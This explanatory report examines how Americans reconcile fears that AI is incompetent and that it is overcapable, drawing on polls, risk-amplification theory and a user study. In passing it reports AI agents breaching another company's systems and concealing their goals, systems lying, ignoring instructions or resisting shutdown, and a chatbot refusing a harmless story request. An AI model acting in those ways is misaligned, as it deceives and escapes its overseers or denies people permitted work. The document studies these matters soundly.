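# How the public reconciles fears of AI incompetence and AI overcapability

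## Two fears about AI and how they can fit together

Many people think that artificial intelligence (AI) makes too many mistakes to be trusted, and many think that it may become too powerful to control. These fears seem to conflict, but some people hold both. How people reconcile them matters for policy. After a well-publicised failure, a voter who concludes that AI is weak may see little need for strict safety rules, while one who concludes that nobody has it under control may want them immediately.

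Incompetence fear is the worry that AI will fail at tasks people have given it. In a familiar example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, the chatbot invents a case, and the lawyer cites it to a judge. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) traces the problem to June 2023, when a US court remarked on fake citations in a filing by a litigant without a lawyer, eight days before the more famous ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of such decisions. In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) reported that it held 2,334 cases. The true number of invented citations must be higher, since the database covers only court decisions that deal with AI-generated material, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Even so, Charlotin told Robert that the cases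 were not that many, all things considered.

Overcapability fear is the worry that AI will become too powerful to control, or will be too good at doing things people do not want done. The clearest example is a system that its makers cannot shut down. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses the term "loss of control" in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* for cases where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Overcapability fear also covers AI that perfectly obeys a harmful order, as when a swindler uses it to write thousands of convincing letters.

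The two kinds of trouble need not increase or decrease together. Charlotin logged 462 court cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline largely to better models. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project with UK government funding that collects reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions, counted more than 300 incidents in July. That was almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Both counts depend on what people notice and report, so neither measures the underlying rate of failure. Still, AI could become more reliable at finding precedents and harder to supervise in the same year.

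### When the two fears conflict, and when they do not

Believing that AI is both hopeless and brilliant is contradictory only if both beliefs are about the same system doing the same task at the same time.

The most common difference between the two fears is probably the date they refer to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from September 2026, contrasted a mid-career manager with an employee of an AI company. The manager uses AI as a search engine and for writing better emails, finds it modestly useful, and does not understand the hype. The employee watches unreleased models improve from week to week and worries that AI could go rogue. One person can hold both opinions, the first about the product they use now and the second about its successor in ten years.

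People also use the word "AI" for very different products. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls AI "a varied and shifting concept". A respondent may have a customer-service bot in mind when answering one question and a military drone when answering the next. Ability can also vary within a single system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, observed that leading systems may excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. A user who sees a model solve a hard math problem and then fail at a simple request has reason to be both awed by it and distrustful of it.

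The two fears can also reinforce each other when an AI system has weak judgement and wide powers. An AI agent is a system that carries out a chain of actions by itself, such as booking travel or changing files on a company's computers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the expert report's concern that because agents act with more autonomy, people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. An agent that misunderstands its instructions is more dangerous if it has access to a payroll.

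Error and misuse are also separate risks. A patient may worry that a chatbot will give bad medical advice and that a criminal will get excellent technical advice from the same chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has one chapter on malicious use and another on malfunctions, but the malfunctions chapter covers both "reliability challenges" and "loss of control". This grouping makes sense from the makers' point of view, because a system that resists shutdown has failed to do what they wanted, however skilfully it resists. But because loss of control requires a competent system, the division between fears of incompetence and fears of overcapability does not exactly match the experts' division between error and misuse.

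A reasonable person can therefore hold both fears, but the people who hold them may not have reasoned their way there. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a shorter article for the Brookings Institution, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that many people have mixed or even inconsistent views. For example, more people worry about AI's effect on employment in general than about its effect on their own livelihood, which may reflect optimism about themselves or a fair estimate of the risk to their own trade. A general dislike of AI could also lead to inconsistent views, because someone who distrusts AI may endorse any criticism of it without considering whether the criticisms agree.

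### Two readings of a failure

A person who holds some mixture of these beliefs could respond to news of an AI system's blunder in three ways. On the reassurance reading, AI is too weak to be dangerous, since a machine that cannot cite a real case is unlikely to take over the world. On the alarm reading, AI is unsafe to rely on or hard to control, since companies are selling a machine that they do not understand, and its next mistake may have worse consequences than a fine. The person could also draw no conclusion about AI's future power, reasoning that a false citation has nothing to do with it.

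The alarm reading combines two thoughts that studies do not always separate. The thought that AI is unsafe to rely on feeds the fear of incompetence, while the thought that it is hard to control feeds the fear of overcapability. People who lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it err, a reaction psychologists call algorithm aversion, show the first thought but perhaps not the second. People can also draw several conclusions from one incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons from a 2026 case in which AI agents under evaluation breached another company's systems. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. A reader who stops after the first lesson may decide that the remedy is better security.

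Older research on hazards gives no reason to expect everyone to interpret AI's mistakes the same way. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) note in *The Social Amplification of Risk* that direct experience can be reassuring, as with driving a car, or alarming, as with tornadoes and floods. A dramatic accident raises perceived risk by making a hazard easier to remember and imagine. Experience can also lower perceived risk by teaching people how far a hazard extends and how to manage it. For example, catching several citations invented by AI can make such errors easier for a lawyer to imagine, while also teaching the lawyer how to manage them.

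A small calculation makes the disagreement exact. The numbers are made up for illustration, and the formula is a bookkeeping device with no survey behind it. Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Adding a term for how much power AI has gives:

perceived danger = power given to AI × chance it goes wrong × harm if it does

In this example, power and chance range from 0 to 1, and harm is fixed at 1. A person starts with power at 0.8 and chance at 0.1, then reads about a failure.

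| | Power | Chance | Harm | Perceived danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the story | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| After it, if power falls a little | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| After it, if power falls a lot | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.06 |

In both outcomes the person now thinks AI is less impressive and more error-prone, but perceived danger nearly doubles in one and drops by a quarter in the other. When the perceived chance of error doubles, perceived danger stays at 0.08 only if perceived power halves to 0.4. The story raises perceived danger if perceived power stays above 0.4 and lowers it if perceived power falls below that. Which belief changes more is an empirical question.

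In the formula, "power" means the access and authority that people give to AI, including the accounts it can use, the machines it runs, and the decisions they leave to it. A person may think less of AI's ability after a failure and still expect companies to install it everywhere. That person's estimate of AI's power hardly changes, so the story can only alarm them. The reassurance reading therefore requires an extra belief, either that nobody will give a weak system much power or that a weak system could not do much harm with it.

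People don't judge risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Kasperson and colleagues point out that, under the technical definition of risk, society should be indifferent between a likely small harm and an unlikely large one whenever those products are equal. Most people are not indifferent, and they also care whether they chose the risk, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe. This matters when comparing the two fears, because a false citation is a frequent, limited harm, while a permanent loss of control would be a single, enormous one.

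### Why some accidents count as warnings

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic set out to explain how people characterise and evaluate hazardous technologies, so that regulators could anticipate the public's response. In this line of research, perceived risk depends on traits such as how controllable and familiar a hazard is and how much dread it inspires. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies this scheme to AI and places it high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, two traits that are associated with higher perceived risk.

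Slovic's work also supplied the idea of signal value, which is how much people treat an accident as evidence of future dangers. In slides from the institute Decision Research, Slovic lists the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl reactor fire and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as high-signal events. He also quotes a 1985 *New Yorker* passage on what makes disasters gripping, "the spectre of suddenly vanishing competence". In the standard example, a train wreck may kill many people but disturb few others, because everyone thinks they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may kill nobody and still cause great concern, if people take it to mean that the experts do not understand or control the risk. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released radiation that was unlikely to kill anyone, but the nuclear industry then faced stricter regulation and greater public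 opposition.

By this logic, AI failures should differ a good deal in what they signal. The first invented citations were news about a strange technology. After more than two thousand instances, and with the well-known remedy of looking up the cited case, they may now be closer to train wrecks. An agent that evades its operators is still unfamiliar. Events other than accidents can also be strong signals. Kasperson and colleagues list the resignation of an official "in conscience" among potentially high-signal events, because it suggests that managers are hiding something. The same month's Axios column described such a case, in which the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that drew 142 million views on X.

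The nuclear comparison fits AI badly in one respect. A reactor is dangerous when it breaks down, so people don't take a breakdown as evidence that reactors are harmless. But part of the fear about AI is of a system that works extremely well, and to people with that fear, a breakdown can seem reassuring. Signal value explains why a failure might matter so much, but not whether it would increase or reduce people's fear.

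Signal value is part of a wider theory, the social amplification of risk, which deals with how far a signal travels. Kasperson and colleagues wanted to know why some risks that experts consider minor cause strong public concern, while people pay little attention to serious ones such as indoor radon. In their account, information about a risk passes through "stations" such as scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each station filters and interprets the information, then passes on a version that can be stronger or weaker than the original. Heavy coverage, open disputes among experts, dramatic presentation and loaded symbols tend to strengthen it. People's responses then have further consequences, which spread outward like ripples in a pond. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, rival French cheesemakers celebrated at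 first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%. Spillover, in which people judge other AI systems by the failure of one, would be the same process.

The theory suits AI because most people know the technology's gravest risks only second-hand. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites research finding that media coverage influences opinion, especially about new technologies that ordinary citizens have little personal experience with. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) found something like amplification in online discussions of chatbots, where users added one feared consequence to another until the danger seemed larger than any single incident. Such posts come from people who chose to write them, so they are poor evidence about the general public. The theory also has limits, and Kasperson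 and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework". It is better at describing reactions afterwards than at predicting them, and almost any outcome is compatible with it because it allows for reactions to weaken as well as strengthen.

### What to know about the surveys

Pollsters can survey a probability panel, whose members are recruited at random from the population (for instance, from a list of postal addresses), or an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer. They weight the volunteers' answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education, but weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured. This is a particular worry in polls about AI, because people who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other people are.

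The margin of error is how far a survey result may differ from the true value because of chance in who was sampled. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is at most about 1.96 × √(0.25/n) for a simple random sample of n people, or 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and a little over 4 for 500. The margin for a comparison between two groups of 500 is about 6 points, so small gaps between groups such as users and non-users of AI are often due to chance. The formula assumes random selection, so it is at best a rough guide for opt-in panels. It also does not account for badly worded questions.

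Question wording affects how many people appear to hold both fears. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, such as "AI may become too powerful to control", so a pair of agree/disagree items, one for each fear, can exaggerate the overlap. A forced choice ("which worries you more?") removes that bias but splits people who hold both fears into opposing groups. Separate totals also leave the overlap uncertain. If 60% of a sample agreed with one statement and 70% with the other, the share agreeing with both could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, and only a cross-tabulation of the answers would show the actual figure. Dreksler and colleagues, in the Brookings article, also warn that answers about automation can change greatly with the time horizon, such as five years or a lifetime. When a question gives no date, respondents must decide whether to rate current or future AI.

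Polls taken at one moment cannot show what caused an opinion. People who use AI every day may fear it less because they use it, or they may use it because they already feared it less. Researchers can address this problem by randomly assigning participants to read either a story about an AI failure or something neutral, then asking both groups the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce is an effect of the story.

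## What polls show about each fear

Most Americans accept that AI makes mistakes, and most are also concerned that it could threaten human survival. Different pollsters measured these views almost a year apart, so estimating how many people hold both requires some arithmetic and judgement.

### Doubts about AI's competence

The most detailed figures on fear of AI incompetence come from *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin-Madison report on a web survey of 2,519 US adults conducted from 7 to 16 October 2025. In the survey, 74.4% agreed slightly or strongly that "Even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong", and 5.1% disagreed. 65.6% agreed that AI may get a factual question wrong, and 53.3% said they had received a false answer that sounded real.

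These answers show awareness of error more than fear of it. Eom and colleagues list them under knowledge of "hallucinations", AI's false or invented statements, and a person can know that a chatbot makes mistakes without being afraid of them. Their questions about trust come closer to measuring fear. Only 22.3% agreed that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content, "can make the right decisions without human supervision", while 52.8% disagreed and 25% took no side. But 48.8% agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content. So at least 26.5% of the sample (48.8% minus 22.3%) agreed that it can produce reliable content but did not agree that it can make the right decisions unsupervised.

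The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from its probability panel from 17 to 23 February 2026 and asked the 51% who never use chatbots why they don't (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Of these non-users, 45% called "I don't trust them to give accurate information" a major reason and 30% called it a minor one. Those who called it a major reason make up about 23% of all adults. More non-users cited lack of interest (60%) or worry about their personal information (54%) as a major reason. Users have doubts too, as those who get health information from chatbots are more likely to call it convenient than accurate (Pew Research Center, April 2026).

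In an earlier survey of 5,023 adults, from 9 to 15 June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked whether AI would ever reach a point where respondents would trust it with important decisions in their lives. 13% said yes, 54% said no, and 33% were unsure. The word "ever" extends the question to future systems, so some of the 54% may expect AI to become very capable and still not want it deciding for them.

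The same survey suggests that few people consider AI dangerous mainly because it makes mistakes. Pew found that 57% of respondents rated AI's risks for society as high or very high, and asked 1,515 of them for their main reason in their own words. Just 3% mentioned AI mistakes, and 6% said that AI was unproven or that they did not trust it. Another 17% named a lack of human control over AI, including 9% who spoke of AI taking over, and 11% named scams, hacking and other bad uses. The largest group, 27%, thought that AI erodes human abilities and connections, mostly by making people dependent or lazy, which AI is more likely to do if it works fairly well.

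Pew asked only for the main reason, so the 3% doesn't measure how many people worry about errors. It does show that few people give errors as their main reason for seeing AI as a risk to society, even though many believe AI makes mistakes.

### Fears of AI's power

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, 73% of US adults were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The poll followed a run of public warnings about rogue AI agents, so concern may have been near a peak.

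The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" drew 52%, and "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" drew 33%. Most of the rest gave no opinion. Both answers can express overcapability fear, which covers AI that obeys harmful orders as well as AI that acts on its own. The 33% may also include some incompetence fear, because an autonomous agent can do harm by making mistakes.

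The Wisconsin survey may help explain the emphasis on misuse. In it, 41.5% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33.3% disagreed. Anyone who believes this has much more reason to fear the people instructing an AI than to fear that the AI will rebel.

In November 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,989 US adults more bluntly how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned in September 2026, whereas the two groups had been almost level in 2023. Even the liberals' figure is well below Quinnipiac's 73% for the whole public.

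Other polls that September found majorities worried about AI's power. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, although the public is also optimistic about AI's contribution to science. In a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

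Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Most of these people presumably expect AI to become good enough to do many jobs, since few employers would keep replacing staff with a machine that could not do the work. They could expect this without thinking AI is superhuman. Gallup also found that Americans increasingly regard AI as comparable to people, but not better.

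On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. The same month, after a week of public warnings about AI, it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The British question measures whether people find extinction plausible, while the American one measures how they feel about it, so even identical percentages would not mean that the two publics agree.

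### Whether people think AI is overrated

People who find AI's failures reassuring probably also think that others make too much of AI. Pew asked about something close to this belief in June 2025. It asked the 4,831 respondents who had heard at least a little about AI whether, based on everything they had heard and read, AI had been "made a bigger deal than it really is", made a smaller deal than it really is, or "described about right".

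Of those respondents, 22% answered bigger, 38% smaller and 38% about right. Among all adults, including those who had heard nothing about AI, the shares were 21%, 36% and 36%, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast 80,000 Hours that she found it notable that as many people thought AI was underplayed as thought it was fairly described.

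In mid-2025, people who thought AI was understated outnumbered those who thought it was exaggerated by 15 percentage points, a gap far larger than chance would produce in a sample of that size. These figures count against the idea that most people see AI as weak and overhyped.

The true share who hold the reassurance reading could be above or below 21%, though, because the question mentions neither danger nor failure. Some people think AI is dangerous because it is overrated and companies will trust it with work it cannot do. They would answer "bigger" and still be alarmed. Others think AI will transform the economy but find talk of extinction silly, and they might answer "smaller" or "about right" while feeling quite safe. The question also predates the warnings and incidents of 2026.

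### How many people hold both fears

The Wisconsin survey makes a rough estimate possible, because it included a statement closer to overcapability fear. In all, 59.4% agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will "cross boundaries that should never be crossed". Suppose that every respondent rated both this statement and the one about definitive answers. Then 25.6% did not agree that a definitive answer might be wrong. Even if all of those people agreed about the boundaries, the remaining agreement about boundaries must have come from people who agreed with both statements:

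minimum overlap = 74.4% + 59.4% − 100% = 33.8%

The overlap can be at most 59.4%, the size of the smaller group. If the two opinions were unrelated, the overlap would be 0.744 × 0.594, or about 44%. If the sample were random, sampling error could move the minimum overlap by about 3 points either way.

The statement about boundaries is an imperfect measure of overcapability fear. Respondents may be thinking of a moral boundary, such as one against imitating a dead relative's voice, which an ordinary AI system can do. The statement also concerns AI in science and technology, which leaves out much of what people fear. The statement about definitive answers measures knowledge, so the overlap probably includes people who know that AI makes mistakes but don't worry about them.

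Stricter or more direct questions can replace either statement. For incompetence, the 52.8% who denied that generative AI can make the right decisions unsupervised are a better measure of distrust. For overcapability, Quinnipiac's 73% comes from a question directly about human survival. Combining two surveys is valid if both represent the same public and opinion did not change between October 2025 and September 2026. The second condition is doubtful, so the lower half of the table is rougher than the upper half.

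| Doubt about AI's competence | Fear of AI's power | Minimum holding both | If unrelated | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer might be wrong (74.4%) | AI will cross boundaries (59.4%) | 33.8% | 44.2% | 59.4% |
| AI cannot decide rightly unsupervised (52.8%) | AI will cross boundaries (59.4%) | 12.2% | 31.4% | 52.8% |
| A definitive answer might be wrong (74.4%) | AI could threaten survival (73%) | 47.4% | 54.3% | 73.0% |
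| AI cannot decide rightly unsupervised (52.8%) | AI could threaten survival (73%) | 25.8% | 38.5% | 52.8% |

A fair guess is that 30% to 50% of American adults hold both beliefs in some form. The true figure would be higher than the "unrelated" column if a general dislike of AI contributes to both beliefs, and lower if the reassurance reading is right.

The minimum overlap in every row is above zero, so some people must hold both beliefs if the surveys are accurate. But only 37.8% strongly agreed that a definitive answer might be wrong, and only 38% were very concerned about survival. Those figures add up to less than 100%, so it is possible that no one holds both beliefs strongly.

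Some respondents agree with almost anything, which would inflate the overlap. The Wisconsin survey also included false statements about AI, which provide a partial check. Only 8.6% agreed that AI with an internet connection will never make things up, so people who agree with everything can account for only a small part of the 74.4%. A milder tendency to agree when in doubt could still have added to the 59.4%, since "boundaries" is vague enough to leave respondents unsure.

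A cross-tabulation would show whether the same people hold both fears, but pollsters more often break their results down by respondents' characteristics. Eom and colleagues give separate figures by party, age, gender, education and income, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) divides its results by party, age and use of AI. Such breakdowns may do little to identify the people who hold both fears. When the research group Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI in October 2025, its statistical model of respondents' backgrounds, including age and politics, explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned they were.

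Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which draws on polling of more than 10,000 Americans from April to August 2025, comes closer to showing the two fears side by side. Two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave in their own words were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can exploit it, and that nobody controls or regulates it enough. The public evidently sees both fears as safety concerns, but a list of reasons cannot show how many individuals had more than one in mind.

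### Why the polls disagree

Inaccuracy was one of the main reasons people gave Civiqs for calling AI unsafe, but only 3% of those who told Pew that AI's risks were high gave its mistakes as the main reason. Part of the gap exists because Pew counted misinformation and deepfakes separately from mistakes. The questions also differ. Asking people whether they trust AI to be safe invites them to think about using it, where the most obvious problem is a wrong answer, while asking about risks to society as a whole makes them think of larger dangers.

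The same public can look frightened or fairly relaxed about AI, depending on whether a poll asks about emotions or products. In August 2026, half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI and 30% as angry, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. In the Wisconsin survey, about half agreed that generative AI can produce reliable content. These results are compatible, because someone may be happy with a chatbot's recipes and still worry about AI in general. A poll that asks only about emotions also doesn't identify their cause. People who say they are worried could be thinking of killer robots, losing a job or court cases invented by a chatbot.

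People use the word "AI" for very different products, and this affects their answers to polls. Gottfried and colleagues asked respondents for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, images and videos at 7%, and generative AI and large language models at 6%. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned AI agents, the systems behind many of the year's warnings about loss of control. When asked whether AI makes mistakes, many people therefore probably judge a chatbot they have used or heard about. When asked about "future AI systems" and human survival, they have to imagine something else, and some may draw on films.

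The way pollsters define AI can also affect the answers. Eom and colleagues described AI to respondents as a technology that in some cases works without human supervision, with examples including self-driving cars, military programs and law enforcement. They later described generative AI as "a tool" that creates new content. When the same people rated the risk to society, 48.6% chose one of the top two levels for AI and 40.3% did for generative AI. The published tables label those levels slightly differently, so the scale may explain part of the gap. When people rated the risk to themselves, the gap was much smaller, at 24.1% for AI and about 23% for generative AI. The broader term seems to raise people's fears for society more than their fears for themselves.

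Leaving out the word "AI" also appears to affect people's answers. In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. Because AI is a technology, this broader question should produce at least as much concern as a question about AI. Yet when YouGov asked about AI in September, more than 41% of both liberals and conservatives were concerned. News in the six months between the polls may explain some of the difference, but a specific technology is probably also easier to picture as a threat.

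Concern is also different from a judgement of likelihood, since a parent can be very concerned about a disease that they know is rare. A 2023 YouGov poll asked about nine possible causes of human extinction and found that their order changed somewhat depending on whether people rated likelihood or concern. AI came near the bottom by likelihood, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 67% for world war. One American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion, which suggests that such polls partly measure a readiness to worry.

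Small differences in wording change how much a respondent must believe to agree that AI threatens humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, and a respondent can be concerned about that while thinking extinction very improbable. YouGov uses the wording that AI "will cause" the end of humanity, which may be one reason it finds less concern. Time limits also change what respondents are agreeing to. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50, which separates people who fear AI in the near future from those who fear it decades from now.

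The answers a poll offers affect its results. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. In February, Pew had found a similar majority, 63%, but it also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Only 19% called the pace about right and 2% too slow. The polls were eight months apart, but the difference suggests that some of the people who seem content with AI's progress have no firm view of it. The majority is harder to interpret, because people can answer "too fast" if they think companies are releasing products before they work or if they think AI will soon escape human control.

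## Whether using AI and knowing its errors makes people less afraid

People who use AI every day have the most chances to see it make mistakes. If seeing mistakes reassures people, daily users should be less afraid of AI than people who rarely use it, and more afraid if it alarms them. Comparing users with non-users is a rough first test, as is comparing people who know a lot about AI with people who know little.

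### How worried users are

In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Daily users make up 27% of adults, so the figure for everyone else must be about 51%:

(50% − 0.27 × 48%) ÷ 0.73 ≈ 50.7%

The gap is a little under 3 points. Chance alone could produce a gap of about that size even in a random sample of 5,154 people, and this sample was opt-in. Daily use therefore seems to make little or no difference to whether people are worried, though we can't tell from the question what they are worried about.

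Other studies find that users view AI more positively than non-users do. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of students at several institutions, found that greater use of generative AI was moderately correlated with less worry and scepticism. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans and found that most non-users had a negative opinion of both the abilities and the impact of generative AI, while most users had a positive opinion of both. People who considered themselves proficient were the most positive. Both studies asked about generative AI, a product that users know, while the Rutgers figure concerns AI in general.

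Frequent use is also probably a poor measure of how many errors people have seen. Most of the users Li and colleagues surveyed remembered a good experience with generative AI, but most could not remember a bad one. In the Wisconsin survey, by contrast, just over half of respondents said they had received a false answer that sounded real. Some users may not count a wrong answer as a bad experience, and others may never have noticed one, since false answers look much like true ones unless they check.

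National trends offer little evidence that using AI calms people. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Concern hardly changed over roughly the same period. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2024, 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In June 2026 the figure was 52% (Pew Research Center, 2026). If taking up chatbots had moved one in five new users out of the "more concerned" group, the national figure would have dropped by about 3 points, because new users were 16% of adults. That drop is just large enough for samples of this size to detect. Use may still have calmed people while two years of news about AI alarmed them.

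Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that fewer Americans than in 2023 think AI is worse than people at driving a car (down seven points), giving financial advice (down six) or giving medical advice (down five). If AI's incompetence had comforted people, they should have become more afraid as they came to see it as more capable. But the share who thought AI did more harm than good was almost the same in 2026 (39%) as in 2023 (40%). It had dipped to 31% in 2025 before rising again, so it clearly responds to something other than this slow change in perceived ability.

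### Which failures people notice

Li and colleagues wanted to know which failures people are aware of and what harm they expect from them. They wrote 24 short scenarios, most of them about a fictional chatbot called Waso, to illustrate 12 types of failure. Many of the scenarios came from databases of real AI incidents, and others from personal anecdotes. Eight people with training in responsible AI checked the scenarios, with four people reviewing each one. For 21 scenarios, at least three of the four reviewers agreed with the label. The research team settled the remaining three scenarios by discussion.

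Each participant read one randomly chosen scenario. Half read only what the user was trying to do, such as finding a nut-free recipe for a guest with an allergy, and suggested what might go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong and rated how likely something similar was in real life. Everyone then described a possible consequence and said who should deal with the potential harms of generative AI.

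Among those who had to think of a failure themselves, 26.7% suggested invented facts and 27.8% suggested otherwise poor output, such as text that sounds robotic. Fewer mentioned these problems before they read a scenario. When explaining their opinion of generative AI's abilities, 15.3% mentioned invented facts, 10.5% poor output, and 54.8% had only good things to say. These figures cover only what came to mind unprompted, so they understate how many people know that AI makes mistakes.

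Participants rarely thought of failures that occur before a chatbot writes anything, such as a company gathering personal data without consent. They also rarely thought of malicious use, although it is common in reported incidents. Non-users brought up data practices more often than users did, and one of them complained that generative AI is "built on the theft of intellectual properties". This makes sense because people can read about copyright disputes without using a chatbot, but have to use one to catch it inventing a fact. Users and non-users may therefore be judging AI by different failures.

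The harms people expected depended heavily on the scenario. The table gives one example of each type of failure, with the harm participants named most often after reading what went wrong. Only 18 to 21 participants read each version of a scenario, so small differences between the counts are not meaningful.

| Type of failure | What happened in the scenario | Most common harm (number naming it) |
|---|---|---|
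| Invented facts | The chatbot cites a nonexistent law in a dispute over a fence | Legal trouble (17) |
| Lack of common sense | A "nut-free" recipe contains a cereal with nuts | Bodily injury (17) |
| Faulty safety guardrail | The chatbot refuses to write a story with child characters | Lost productivity (8) |
| Output that ignores the context | A summary of assigned reading is gibberish | Lost productivity (12) |
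| Problematic data practices | The chatbot gives out a real person's contact details | Disclosure of private information (10) |
| Poor data quality | The chatbot changes a female chief executive's pronouns to male ones | Stereotyping (6) |
| Unclear limits of the product | A "robot veterinarian" recommends euthanasia for a dog with diarrhoea | Loss of life (12) |
| Unwelcome use | Students have AI write essays that should be their own work | Academic penalties (10) |
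| Malicious use | A writer makes up a fatal train accident | Spread of false beliefs (12) |
| Improper use | A lawyer copies AI output into court filings without checking it | Legal trouble (9) |
| Unanticipated use | An instructor asks the chatbot whether students' essays are AI-generated | Academic penalties (17) |
| Contested use | A celebrity says that compromising pictures are deepfakes | Defamation (12) |

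In a second scenario about a lack of common sense, a quiz host asks a chatbot for African countries beginning with K, and it replies that there are none, overlooking Kenya. Participants mostly expected this to spread a misconception or reduce trust in the chatbot, whereas the same type of failure in the recipe made them think of injury. They also tended to name the same harms whether or not they had read about the failure, so their fears came largely from what the AI was being used for.

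One participant said they had asked AI for recipes but would not do so for a guest with an allergy, because "It could be life and death". This person knows that AI makes mistakes and keeps it away from tasks where a mistake could kill someone, without becoming relaxed or alarmed about AI in general. In terms of the formula for perceived danger, they accept a fairly high chance of error and keep the danger small by giving AI little power. This works only for their own decisions, and doesn't protect them from a restaurant or hospital that trusts AI more than they do.

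Participants' wider worries had little to do with errors. When explaining their opinion of generative AI's impact, 12.8% mentioned job losses, 11.6% environmental harm and 10.4% a loss of creativity or critical thinking, all of which AI could cause while working as intended. Pew's respondents also rarely named AI's mistakes as their main worry.

When asked who should address the harms, 48.9% of respondents named governments or regulators and 46.7% named AI companies. Fewer thought several parties should share the job (29.5%) or named users (11.6%) or the general public (7.1%). Because the question was worded as if somebody should act, it would not have identified people who thought no action was necessary. Still, the respondents were mostly satisfied users, and far more of them named governments and companies than users.

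None of the study's 12 types of failure involves an AI system escaping human control, so it shows what people know about errors and misuse but not how that knowledge affects their fear of AI's power. Participants, recruited through the opt-in platform Prolific, were also unusually familiar with the technology. About 93% had used generative AI, which left only 63 non-users for comparison.

### Whether knowledge calms people

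Frequent AI users do not necessarily know more about AI than other people. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said that they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users averaged 49% correct and the whole sample averaged 48%. If everyone had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", random guessing would average about 50%.

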